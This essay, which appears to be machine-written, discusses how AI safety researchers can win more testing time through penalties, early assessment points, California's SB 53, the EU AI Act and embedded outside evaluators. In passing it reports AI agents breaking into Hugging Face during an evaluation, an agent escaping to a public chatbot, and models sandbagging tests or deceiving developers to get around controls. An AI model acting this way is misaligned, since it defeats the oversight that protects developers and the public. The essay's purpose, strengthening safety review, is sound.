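The researcher who wants three more weeks of testing is asking her company to give up some revenue. At OpenAI, the delay would cost far less than three weeks' total revenue, which would be about $4 billion, because customers would keep paying for the older models. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra after it shelved GPT-6.1. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10 per cent, three weeks without it would cost about $400 million. The cost could be higher if a rival won customers in the meantime, or much lower if most customers were willing to wait.

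On these numbers, an executive who cares only about money would refuse the delay. Waiting would cost 20,000 times as much as the expected Californian penalty and almost ten times the expected European fine. The European fine would justify waiting only if the new model added less than about 1 per cent to revenue.

Better enforcement in California would not make it cheaper for the company to wait. Even if the state were certain to discover the warning, bring a case and win, the company would pay $1 million to avoid a $400 million delay. Under European law, the same executive would wait if the overall chance of the maximum fine rose from 2 per cent to about 19 per cent. More inspectors or better protection for whistleblowers might achieve that increase.

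A stop order changes the calculation because it takes away the revenue the executive was trying to protect. On the same assumptions, a 45-day order like the one in Anthropic's draft would cost about $860 million, so a one in 860 chance of an order would have the same expected cost as a certain $1 million penalty. Judges would very rarely grant such orders under the draft's strict test, but a researcher whose warning could plausibly lead to one would have far more bargaining power than a colleague who could only point to the fine.

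## Checking whether the assessment comes before the decision

An analyst has little bargaining power if her report arrives after the harm, even with the threat of a stop order. Her advice counts most before her employer has committed money and reputation to a plan.

### Why an early warning is worth more

Suppose a dam would cost $90 million and bring benefits of $100 million, but the agency's biologist calculates that losing the salmon would cost the region $20 million. If she reports this before construction begins, the expected gain of $10 million becomes a loss of $10 million, and an honest manager drops the project. But once the agency has spent $60 million, finishing the dam takes only another $30 million and is worth $50 million even after subtracting the loss of the salmon, so the same honest manager finishes it.

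Nobody in this example ignored the biologist or reasoned badly. Real managers also have reputations to protect, as the Corps did with its dams. Smaller changes follow the same pattern, since a fish ladder is cheaper to add to a drawing than to a finished dam.

An AI developer has done most of its spending on a model by the time anyone discusses releasing it. A safety researcher who objects at that point is asking her managers to give up revenue from a model they have already paid for. But a company can rework a model more easily than an agency can rework a dam. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it hoped to train later models from the same base, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

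### How long environmental reviews take

Environmental impact statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years from the first public notice to the decision, according to the Council on Environmental Quality. The median was 3.5 years, and a quarter took more than six. In *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward*, Adelman, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that critics of NEPA focus too much on the average, although agencies write full statements for only about 1 per cent of the actions the law covers. The shorter environmental assessments take 1 to 1.5 years on average, and categorical exclusions take between a day and half a year.

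In 2023, Congress gave agencies two years to finish statements and one year to finish assessments. In July 2025, it let project sponsors pay 125 per cent of a review's expected cost to have the agency finish in half the time.

The Interior Department had already gone much further that April, after President Trump declared a national energy emergency. It planned to complete environmental assessments for energy and mineral projects in about 14 days and full impact statements in about 28. In May it approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. The mine reused an old site, so there was less to study than at a new dam. But 11 days is too short for a biologist to count salmon through a season, so she can only use existing data. Very short reviews encourage the kind of recycled analysis that failed before Deepwater Horizon.

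### How much of the delay comes from review

The 4.5 years include a lot of time when nobody was studying the environment. An agency may be waiting for money, or the sponsor may be redesigning the project. Agencies also use NEPA to coordinate the permits that other laws require, so people may blame NEPA for delays caused by those laws. Adelman and colleagues think the main administrative causes of delay are too few staff, staff without the right expertise, and policies that differ between offices.

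No reliable breakdown of the average into review, funding, design and litigation exists, but partial figures are available for wind and solar power. In a survey of developers, environmental regulation caused delays or cancellations in fewer than 15 per cent of projects. Between 2010 and 2021, opponents brought federal environmental lawsuits against about 3 per cent of wind projects and less than 1 per cent of solar projects. These figures probably understate the problem for dams, because most wind and solar farms stand on private land and need no federal review.

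Litigation rarely delays projects, but the delays it causes are serious. In 2024 the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours looser permitting rules, reported that in cases that reached federal appeals courts, an average of 4.2 years passed between the publication of a review and the end of the legal challenge. Agencies won about 80 per cent of those cases.

Review can also save time. Ruple and colleagues, whom Adelman and colleagues cite, found that officials designated protected habitat an average of 93 days faster when NEPA applied than when it did not. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that more procedure does not always cause more delay.

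### Twelve releases in two years

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. A two-year review takes at least 12 times as long, and the median impact statement at least 21 times as long. OpenAI had planned an even shorter gap between GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September, and GPT-6.1, which was due in October.

A single interval may not be typical, and an upgrade usually changes less than a new generation of models does. A company can also test a model for longer than 60 days, because staff can begin assessing it before the company has released its predecessor. The gap between releases matters more for how quickly the findings go out of date. If releases continued at that pace, a dozen newer models would have come out by the end of a two-year study of Opus 5.

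What developers have disclosed about testing suggests that the time available has varied widely:

- OpenAI spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.
- In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week that May.
- METR had access to OpenAI's o3 for three weeks before its release in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that some other testers had less than a week.
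- METR had four weeks with GPT-5 before its release in August 2025.

These figures are all at least a year old, and they mix a company's own testing with outsiders' access. OpenAI has argued that automated tests let it do more in less time, which is surely true of some tests. But one person who worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were not discovered until two months into testing. Experiments with people are also hard to speed up, because researchers studying whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, for example, have to wait for the novices to do the work.

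Adelman and colleagues report that informal consultations with wildlife officials under the Endangered Species Act took 26 days on average between 2008 and 2015. Half of the formal consultations, which cover more serious harms, took 61 days or less. A useful expert review can evidently be done in about two months, although these officials were looking at a narrow question and often knew the species already.

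### Why release is often too late

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the agent that reached a public chatbot in September was still in training. An assessment due on release day would have come after both incidents.

OpenAI's governance framework concentrates on released models. It applies the company's risk assessment to models used internally only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader process. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it is released to outside customers. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. It also says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the results, so a researcher can't assume that the group will hear her objection.

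In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst suggests that regulators study how developers work and look for "pause points", the stages at which a firm can readily pass on information. These are useful times for an assessment, because one done when engineers already stop to check their work should take less effort than one that interrupts them. For an advanced model, plausible pause points include the end of the first main stage of training, the start of reinforcement learning, and the day employees begin to use the model. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

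On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed using one of these points. OpenAI said companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases, and OpenAI gives aviation and nuclear power as examples.

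Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The quality of the safety case would also count in the performance reviews of the managers in charge of the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology site.

This would help a safety researcher considerably, because she would need to persuade only one of several managers and could do so before the company had spent the money. But all of those managers work for OpenAI, and the company describes full safety cases as an aspiration. The guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

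Once a training run has started, some decisions must be made too quickly for anyone to write a document first. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI told staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, though, training continued for hours after an alert. Under OpenAI's later guidelines, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. A good safety case would set such rules in advance, so that an engineer on a night shift does not have to find someone with the authority to stop the run.

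### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | What staff can still change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Training data, containment, monitoring, whether to train at all | Nobody can test the finished model yet |
| Internal deployment | Which employees use the model and what it can access | Too late for accidents in training |
| Release | Safeguards and launch date | The company has spent most of the money |
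| Capability threshold | Whatever remains open when a test detects the capability | The test may miss it |
| Fixed calendar | Any work under way on the due date | A model can launch between dates |

A capability threshold is attractive because it doesn't delay weak models. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability level, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026, in Greek). Their proposal would base these levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

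That measure has problems, some of which OpenAI acknowledges. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed sandbagging as a subject for further research rather than an area where it already had mature tests.

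The start of a training run is much harder to miss, since a company has to reserve a lot of computing power for it. It makes sense to require a short assessment then and a second one before employees use the model, when staff have something to test. Thresholds could determine how much work each assessment needs, and regularly scheduled assessments could cover models that the other triggers miss.

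### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts may become the first state to require outside risk evaluations several times a year. Its Senate passed an economic development bill with this requirement in July 2026. The amendment, printed as *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026), would require a large developer to publish a report on catastrophic risks at least every 180 days and hire outside evaluators to assess its models at least every 120 days. The evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models and would state whether they disagreed with its report.

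The developer's report would cover models used only inside the company if they were materially more capable than anything it had released. This is better than requiring a report only when a model is released, but it does not require an assessment before a training run.

Evaluating models every 120 days is still slow if a developer releases one every 60 days. Suppose a developer releases a model the day after an evaluation. The next evaluation might be almost 120 days away, and the evaluators would have another 30 days to publish after delivering their report to the company. By then the developer could have released two newer models. The report could still influence the next decision, but probably not the decision about the model it describes.

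Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Anthropic supports the proposal, but OpenAI warns that the evaluations would still delay cybersecurity models that could protect people. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compares the evaluations to taking an engine apart and rebuilding it, and the annual audit in Illinois to a car inspection. Frequent evaluations would take up engineers' time, but the amendment doesn't require a release to wait for an evaluation, so OpenAI could launch a useful security model while the evaluators were still working.

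Selbst worried that private assessors would depend on money and repeat business from the companies they assess. The amendment partly addresses this by forbidding payment that depends on the result and telling the attorney general to look for public or pooled funding. Until such funding exists, developers would pay the evaluators.

The House and the governor still have to agree. A committee of negotiators from both chambers had the bill in mid-November and has until 5 January 2027 to finish, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026).

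### Would waiting hand the lead to a rival?

Unlike a dam agency, which has no competitor for its stretch of river, an AI developer that waits may fall behind a less careful company. Anthropic cited this risk when it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI says that its pauses in 2026 hurt its competitive position, and that it made such choices without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

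How far a developer falls behind by waiting for an assessment depends on whether the wait also delays the next model. Suppose the wait adds 14 days to a 60-day release cycle. If the developer cannot start the next model until it has released the current one, it drops from about six releases a year to five and falls further behind each time. If it trains the next model on schedule while staff assess the current one, it still makes about six releases a year, each 14 days late. Few customers would notice a constant two-week delay.

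Assessments early enough to prevent accidents are also the most likely to slow work on the next model. Developers use their own models to help build new ones, so a delay before internal deployment can hold back research. Help Net Security reported that tighter security after the Hugging Face attack caused OpenAI "significant costs and delays to frontier research". The objection that assessments slow research is therefore stronger against a long wait before training or internal use than against a wait before release.

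The risk of losing ground to rivals mostly counts against a company waiting alone. Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would let companies take precautions without falling behind, though InfoCom notes that the two left open who would enforce those standards. A law could require every large developer within its reach to wait equally, but it couldn't bind a foreign rival. A company can also make its restraint conditional. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had the lead, release no new top model before the end of the year unless a competitor caught up.

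Companies have already tolerated some delay. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August. Both delays had downsides, but each was longer than most steps in a two-month assessment would need to be.

### A sample calendar

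Suppose a developer wants to improve an existing base model with a month of reinforcement learning and release the result on day 60. The dates below are illustrative.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Before training starts, safety staff submit a short safety case that states what the model may learn to do, how the company will contain it and which test results would stop the run |
| 1–28 | Engineers train the model, and safety staff and outside evaluators test a saved copy each week |
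| 29–33 | Safety staff review the model before other employees use it |
| 34–47 | Safety staff and outside evaluators test the nearly final version |
| 48 | Safety staff submit their findings and any objections |
| 51 | The responsible manager answers each objection in writing |
| 52–59 | Engineers make changes and safety staff repeat the affected tests |
| 60 | The company releases the model or announces a new date |

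The staff would have to write the safety case while finishing work on the previous model. The review before internal use holds the model back for five days. Most of the later testing can happen while other employees prepare the launch. The evaluators get two weeks with the nearly final version, which is less than METR had with GPT-5, so they also need the weekly copies.

Nine days before a launch, the researcher discovered that a model could help a novice with a pathogen, and she wanted three more weeks. If she found the same problem on day 34 of this calendar, she would have 26 days. She might also find it in one of the weekly copies, while engineers could still change the training.

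Some studies take longer than 60 days, such as a trial of whether a model makes its users more isolated over several months. Staff can run these across several releases and add the latest results to each assessment. They should record which model each result came from, and repeat the study if a new model behaves very differently. Otherwise the developer could rely on figures from a much weaker model.

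## What current AI laws and pledges let safety staff invoke

When a product manager wants to launch on time, a safety researcher asking for three more weeks of tests can sometimes say that launching without them would break the law. In other cases, she can only remind him of what the company's leaders promised.

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are in force. New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, whose independent audits begin in 2028. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, about the people who evaluate AI systems. That month six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff.

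| Measure | What it covers | When | Who sees the most | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from released models and internal use; critical incidents | By release day; every three months for internal use; 15 days for most incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services, which gets summaries | In force |
| EU AI Act and its code | Systemic risk; serious incidents | Before release, with updates; 2 to 15 days for incidents | European AI Office | In force |
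| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Incidents within 72 hours | State officials | Starts in January |
| SB 315 | Independent audit | Yearly | The auditor | Audits start in 2028 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards and a register for evaluators | No date for developers | Nobody | Signed in September |
| White House accord | Whether a company's controls work | No dates | A committee of the company's board | Voluntary |
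| Anthropic's access for METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Continuing | Six METR staff | Began in October |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Topics agreed with each assessor | Pilots, two of them lasting six weeks and four months | The assessors, within an agreed scope | Agreed in November |

SB 53 and the European code both treat the company as the author of its assessments. Neither requires a named executive to sign an assessment or the company to record that an employee disagreed.

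### How SB 53 turns a promise into a duty

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include how the company defines dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside testers, and how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The company chooses what to promise on each subject, and the law does not set a level of risk at which it must stop.

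This helps a researcher when the company has skipped a step. OpenAI's framework, for example, calls for a report on a model's safeguards before release. If nobody has written it as launch approaches, she can tell her manager that launching without it would probably break Californian law. But if the report exists and she thinks its conclusion is wrong, SB 53 gives her much less to invoke, because the framework allows the chief executive to overrule her and accept the remaining risk.

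A framework law makes it illegal for a company to break its commitments but lets the company write them. Companies have a reason to keep the wording vague, because a prosecutor can check each specific commitment. The wording can decide whether a company has broken a commitment. The Midas Project, for example, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied, according to Fortune, that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

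A developer can also change the framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so it could seemingly weaken a commitment, release a model the next day and disclose the change weeks later. A court might hold that the published version still bound the company in the meantime, but no court has ruled on this.

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a report on carrying out SB 53 in November. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, written with a group led by Scott Singer, defends the law's basic design. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, and a legislature that fixes detailed rules too early may entrench bad ones. So SB 53 trusts the companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they claim. How detailed the frameworks should be is one of the choices the report treats as still open, and it is probably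 the one that matters most to staff. A researcher can't accuse her manager of breaking a commitment to "take appropriate measures". (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI. Another writer now works at the state office that receives the companies' summaries.)

Verification is still weak in California. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

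### Refusing to write a false sentence

SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. This clause may help a researcher more than the duty to follow the framework.

Safety staff supply much of the material for the system card. Suppose a manager wants the card to say that testing found the model gives novices no meaningful help with dangerous pathogens, but a researcher has results that show otherwise. The researcher can refuse to write it and explain that publishing it could violate SB 53. A biologist at a dam-building agency bargains in the same way when she refuses to write a weak chapter on fish.

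The clause exempts statements the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is sensible, since experts disagree about test results. But a company will find it harder to claim good faith if the researcher explained in writing, before publication, why the sentence was wrong. The manager can still respond by deleting the sentence. He can't delete everything, because SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments and their results, but he can keep that summary short.

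### What SB 53 misses

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company can use a model internally without publishing a transparency report. Instead, it sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. The office must limit access to staff who need to know. A researcher worried about an unreleased model can at least ask what the next summary will contain and whether its writers have seen her results.

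Incident reporting under SB 53 is of limited use to safety staff. A critical safety incident usually involves death, bodily injury or harm on the catastrophic scale that the law defines. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it would probably depend on that exception. An employee who sees a smaller escape may have no incident to report, even if the escape is a good warning of a larger one.

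### The European code gives her a number

The AI Act applies to more models than SB 53 does. It presumes systemic risk in a general-purpose model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

A Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show the European Commission that it complies by other means. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for developers' staff, picks out several provisions that a researcher could quote to a manager.

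The code's most concrete provision calls for adequate access to a model before release and recommends at least 20 business days. If the researcher's team received the model two weeks before she found the pathogen problem, and the launch is nine days away, the team will have had fewer than 20 business days by launch. She can then argue that the three extra weeks she wants are close to ordinary European practice. The 20 days are a recommendation, and the manager may have good reasons for a shorter period if the model has barely changed. But he has to give those reasons, whereas under SB 53 he could point out that no minimum exists.

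Evaluators should have enough computing power, staff and engineering help, and access to versions of the model with few safeguards, if any exist. A company must bring in qualified independent evaluators for each new model unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Signatories agree to let staff challenge decisions about risk and to keep risk managers independent, with incentives to estimate risk correctly. A bonus that depends on launching by a certain date would be hard to reconcile with those incentives.

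The company must give the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's remaining risk acceptable and how it decided to proceed. The public may see only a summary. The researcher's objection doesn't have to appear in the full report, but her manager must justify the launch to an outsider who can ask for more information.

The European rules also cover harm to individuals. Kodama and Chen list deadlines of ten days for reporting a death and 15 days for reporting serious harm to health, and neither requires 50 victims. A researcher who thinks a model will encourage suicidal users could therefore warn her manager that a single death may oblige the company to file a report with a root-cause analysis.

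A manager has three reasonable replies. First, the developer can launch in the United States on time and in Europe later. Second, the act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so it may not cover an experimental model like those that attacked Hugging Face. Third, signing the code is voluntary, and a signatory that departs from it can try to show that it complies with the act in another way. For a released model, though, the European rules give safety staff more to cite than any American law in force.

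### New York and Illinois

From January, New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 does, at 72 hours, and require more detailed frameworks. Kodama and Chen consider the two laws otherwise quite similar. The extra detail is more useful to staff than the shorter deadline, because a developer that operates in both states will probably write one framework to satisfy both laws. A researcher in San Francisco can then invoke, under SB 53, every specific commitment the developer adds for New York.

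American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the Illinois law with the other two because all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law's audits could eventually give an overruled researcher a reader outside the company. An auditor asking for the missing safeguards report has the same effect on a manager as a lawyer asking for a biologist's memo. But a yearly audit is slow for a company that releases a model every 60 days, and the audits won't start before 2028.

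### California's laws for evaluators

SB 813 and AB 1405 give safety staff the least to invoke, because neither law requires a developer to have anything assessed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A researcher could at most argue that the tester her company prefers would not qualify.

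The laws address a real problem, which is that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, as Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An evaluator who wants another contract may prefer not to learn that the company overruled an employee. If California later requires audits, it will at least have rules for who may conduct them.

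California may soon strengthen its AI safety rules. On 18 November Newsom published recommendations from experts he had convened. They want the state to set baseline standards itself and to require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California has backed away from a similar idea before. SB 53's vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, which critics called technically infeasible, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

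If legislators adopted the first recommendation, staff would no longer depend on the company's own wording. These are still proposals, so a researcher who cites them can only tell her manager what the law might become.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and has an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

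On paper, the accord suits safety staff rather well. It covers training, which SB 53's transparency reports largely miss, and it commits the company to ensuring "that any issues are remediated", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the accord; had they written in October, they could have cited the commitment their company had signed. The fourth layer would also create a route past the chief executive at a company whose board had no such committee.

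But the accord contains no deadlines and doesn't define an "issue". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. A manager who ignores the accord faces no penalty. The accord also doesn't mention disagreement among staff, so a board committee may receive a report from which a manager has already removed any dissent.

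In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI showed the accord's weakness by firing its three safety researchers two days after signing. The writers help whistleblowers and are hardly neutral, and OpenAI gives a different account of the dismissals. Still, the accord gave the researchers nothing they could use in their defence.

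SB 53 might give the accord some force indirectly. If a company told the public it was running these controls against biological or cyber risks when it was not, it could be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Nobody has tested this argument, and it would cover only false claims about what a company is doing, not a failure to do what it promised.

The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A legislator who wants to require assessments by law could start by quoting that line.

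### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Safety staff can reach an outside evaluator who works on site more easily than they can reach a regulator. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the technical case for allowing such evaluators in. Tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, and many risks depend on company procedures that nobody can test from outside, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo sells evaluations and wanted this kind of access for itself, but the Hugging Face example supports its argument.

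Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may tell them anything they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

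For a researcher at Anthropic, this is more useful than the accord. She can tell her manager that she intends to show METR her results, and he could stop her only by citing one of the excluded categories. METR can publish findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

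According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open as talks went on. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish.

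Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is a bit generous, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) does set an independence standard that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. That addresses one conflict of interest, but the company still decides whom to invite.

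### Narrower access at OpenAI

Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access too, but OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give four organisations narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice.
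- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed. A broader study of monitoring depends on further agreement.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, in what Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as a six-week pilot. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
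- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. SB 53 made following those practices a legal duty, and a researcher whose manager has skipped a step would most want an outsider to check that. The assessors are capable people doing serious projects, which no law forced OpenAI to accept, and the company says it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

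OpenAI also restricts the assessors' contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. An OpenAI researcher with a relevant finding should therefore check whether it falls within one of the four projects. She can ask OpenAI to put her on the list of people METR may consult if her finding concerns the large training run, but probably none of the assessors has a mandate to hear about a rushed launch.

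### Citing a rule in a memo

A researcher who raises a safety concern does better if she names the step the company has missed and the document that requires it. For example, she could write that the framework calls for a safeguards report, that nobody has written one for this version of the model, and that the draft system card describes the safeguards as adequate. If she writes only "I am worried about the pathogen results and think we need more time," a manager can answer by disagreeing.

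She could also state how many business days her team has had with the model, compare that with the European figure of 20, and ask who will explain the difference to the AI Office. She should quote the current version of the framework and note its date, since the company may change the wording before anyone reads her memo.

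## Private companies that must employ protected safety officers

A safety researcher can quote SB 53 to her manager, but her company created her job and can abolish it. Some private employers have less freedom over such jobs. European law requires many companies to appoint a data protection officer and forbids them to punish the officer for doing the job. Boeing employs engineers who approve its aircraft on behalf of the US government. American nuclear plants have to give their quality inspectors some independence from schedule pressure, and the regulator can penalise a plant that retaliates against its staff.

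A law could give a safety officer at an AI developer similar protection. How much it would help her depends largely on the regulator she could turn to.

### Data protection officers in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a data protection officer in nearly every public body, and in any company whose core business involves monitoring people regularly on a large scale or handling a lot of sensitive information, such as health records. The officer advises the company on its legal duties and on assessments of risky projects, monitors its compliance, and acts as the regulator's contact.

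A company must involve its data protection officer early in every issue that concerns personal data, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The company may not tell the officer how to carry out their tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for doing so.

Suppose a company wants to launch an app that predicts depression from how people use their phones. Before it collects any data, it has to assess the risks to users and ask for the officer's advice. She might advise it not to store the predictions. Her managers can overrule her, but they can't order her to change her advice. If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the company's safeguards, the company must consult the national data protection regulator before it goes ahead. The regulator has eight weeks to respond, or 14 in a complex case, and can ban the use of the data.

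The company writes the assessment, so it can avoid the duty to consult the regulator by concluding that its safeguards have dealt with the risk. The data protection officer cannot start a formal consultation herself, but she may raise any matter with the regulator, which is one of her tasks under the GDPR. Tomek Korbak said that talking to METR was his job at OpenAI, but no law made it so, whereas a company that fired a data protection officer for talking to the regulator would break the law.

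Regulators can also step in without a formal consultation. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's regulator said it had not seen a data protection assessment. Bard reached the EU a month later, with changes to its privacy controls. Google has not said what its own officer advised, but the regulator's intervention would have made it much easier for anyone at the company to argue for more time.

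A large AI developer with European customers probably already needs a data protection officer. But the officer's protected tasks concern personal data, so they would not cover an objection to a model that helps novices work with pathogens.

### Two dismissals before the EU's highest court

A company that wants to get rid of an officer can still give another reason for the dismissal. In July 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its head of legal affairs, who had been its data protection officer for less than six months, and said it was outsourcing both functions.

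German law protects data protection officers from dismissal more strictly than the GDPR does. A company that is obliged to have an officer can dismiss her only for just cause, meaning a reason serious enough to end a contract without notice. The protection lasts for a year after she gives up the role. The German courts that heard the facts ruled that a restructuring was not just cause.

In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) accepted the stricter rule, holding that a member state may require just cause even if the dismissal has nothing to do with the officer's tasks. But national law must not force a company to keep an officer who lacks the necessary skills or fails to do the job. In a country without Germany's rule, the Leistritz officer would have had to argue that the restructuring was a pretext.

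In the second case, the chip maker X-FAB removed its data protection officer from that role in 2017 at the request of the German state of Thuringia's data protection authority. He also chaired the works council, which represents employees. The CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) sets the test for a conflict of interest. An officer may hold another post, but not one in which he decides why and how the company processes personal data, because he would then be reviewing his own decisions. The court left German judges to apply the test, and they upheld his removal in June 2023.

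An AI developer that applied the same test would have to separate the researchers who design a model's safeguards from whoever judges whether those safeguards are adequate. The reviewer might then learn of problems later, because people who help with a design often hear about its problems first. The GDPR is meant to avoid this by requiring companies to consult the data protection officer early without letting the officer make the decision.

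### How independent the officers are

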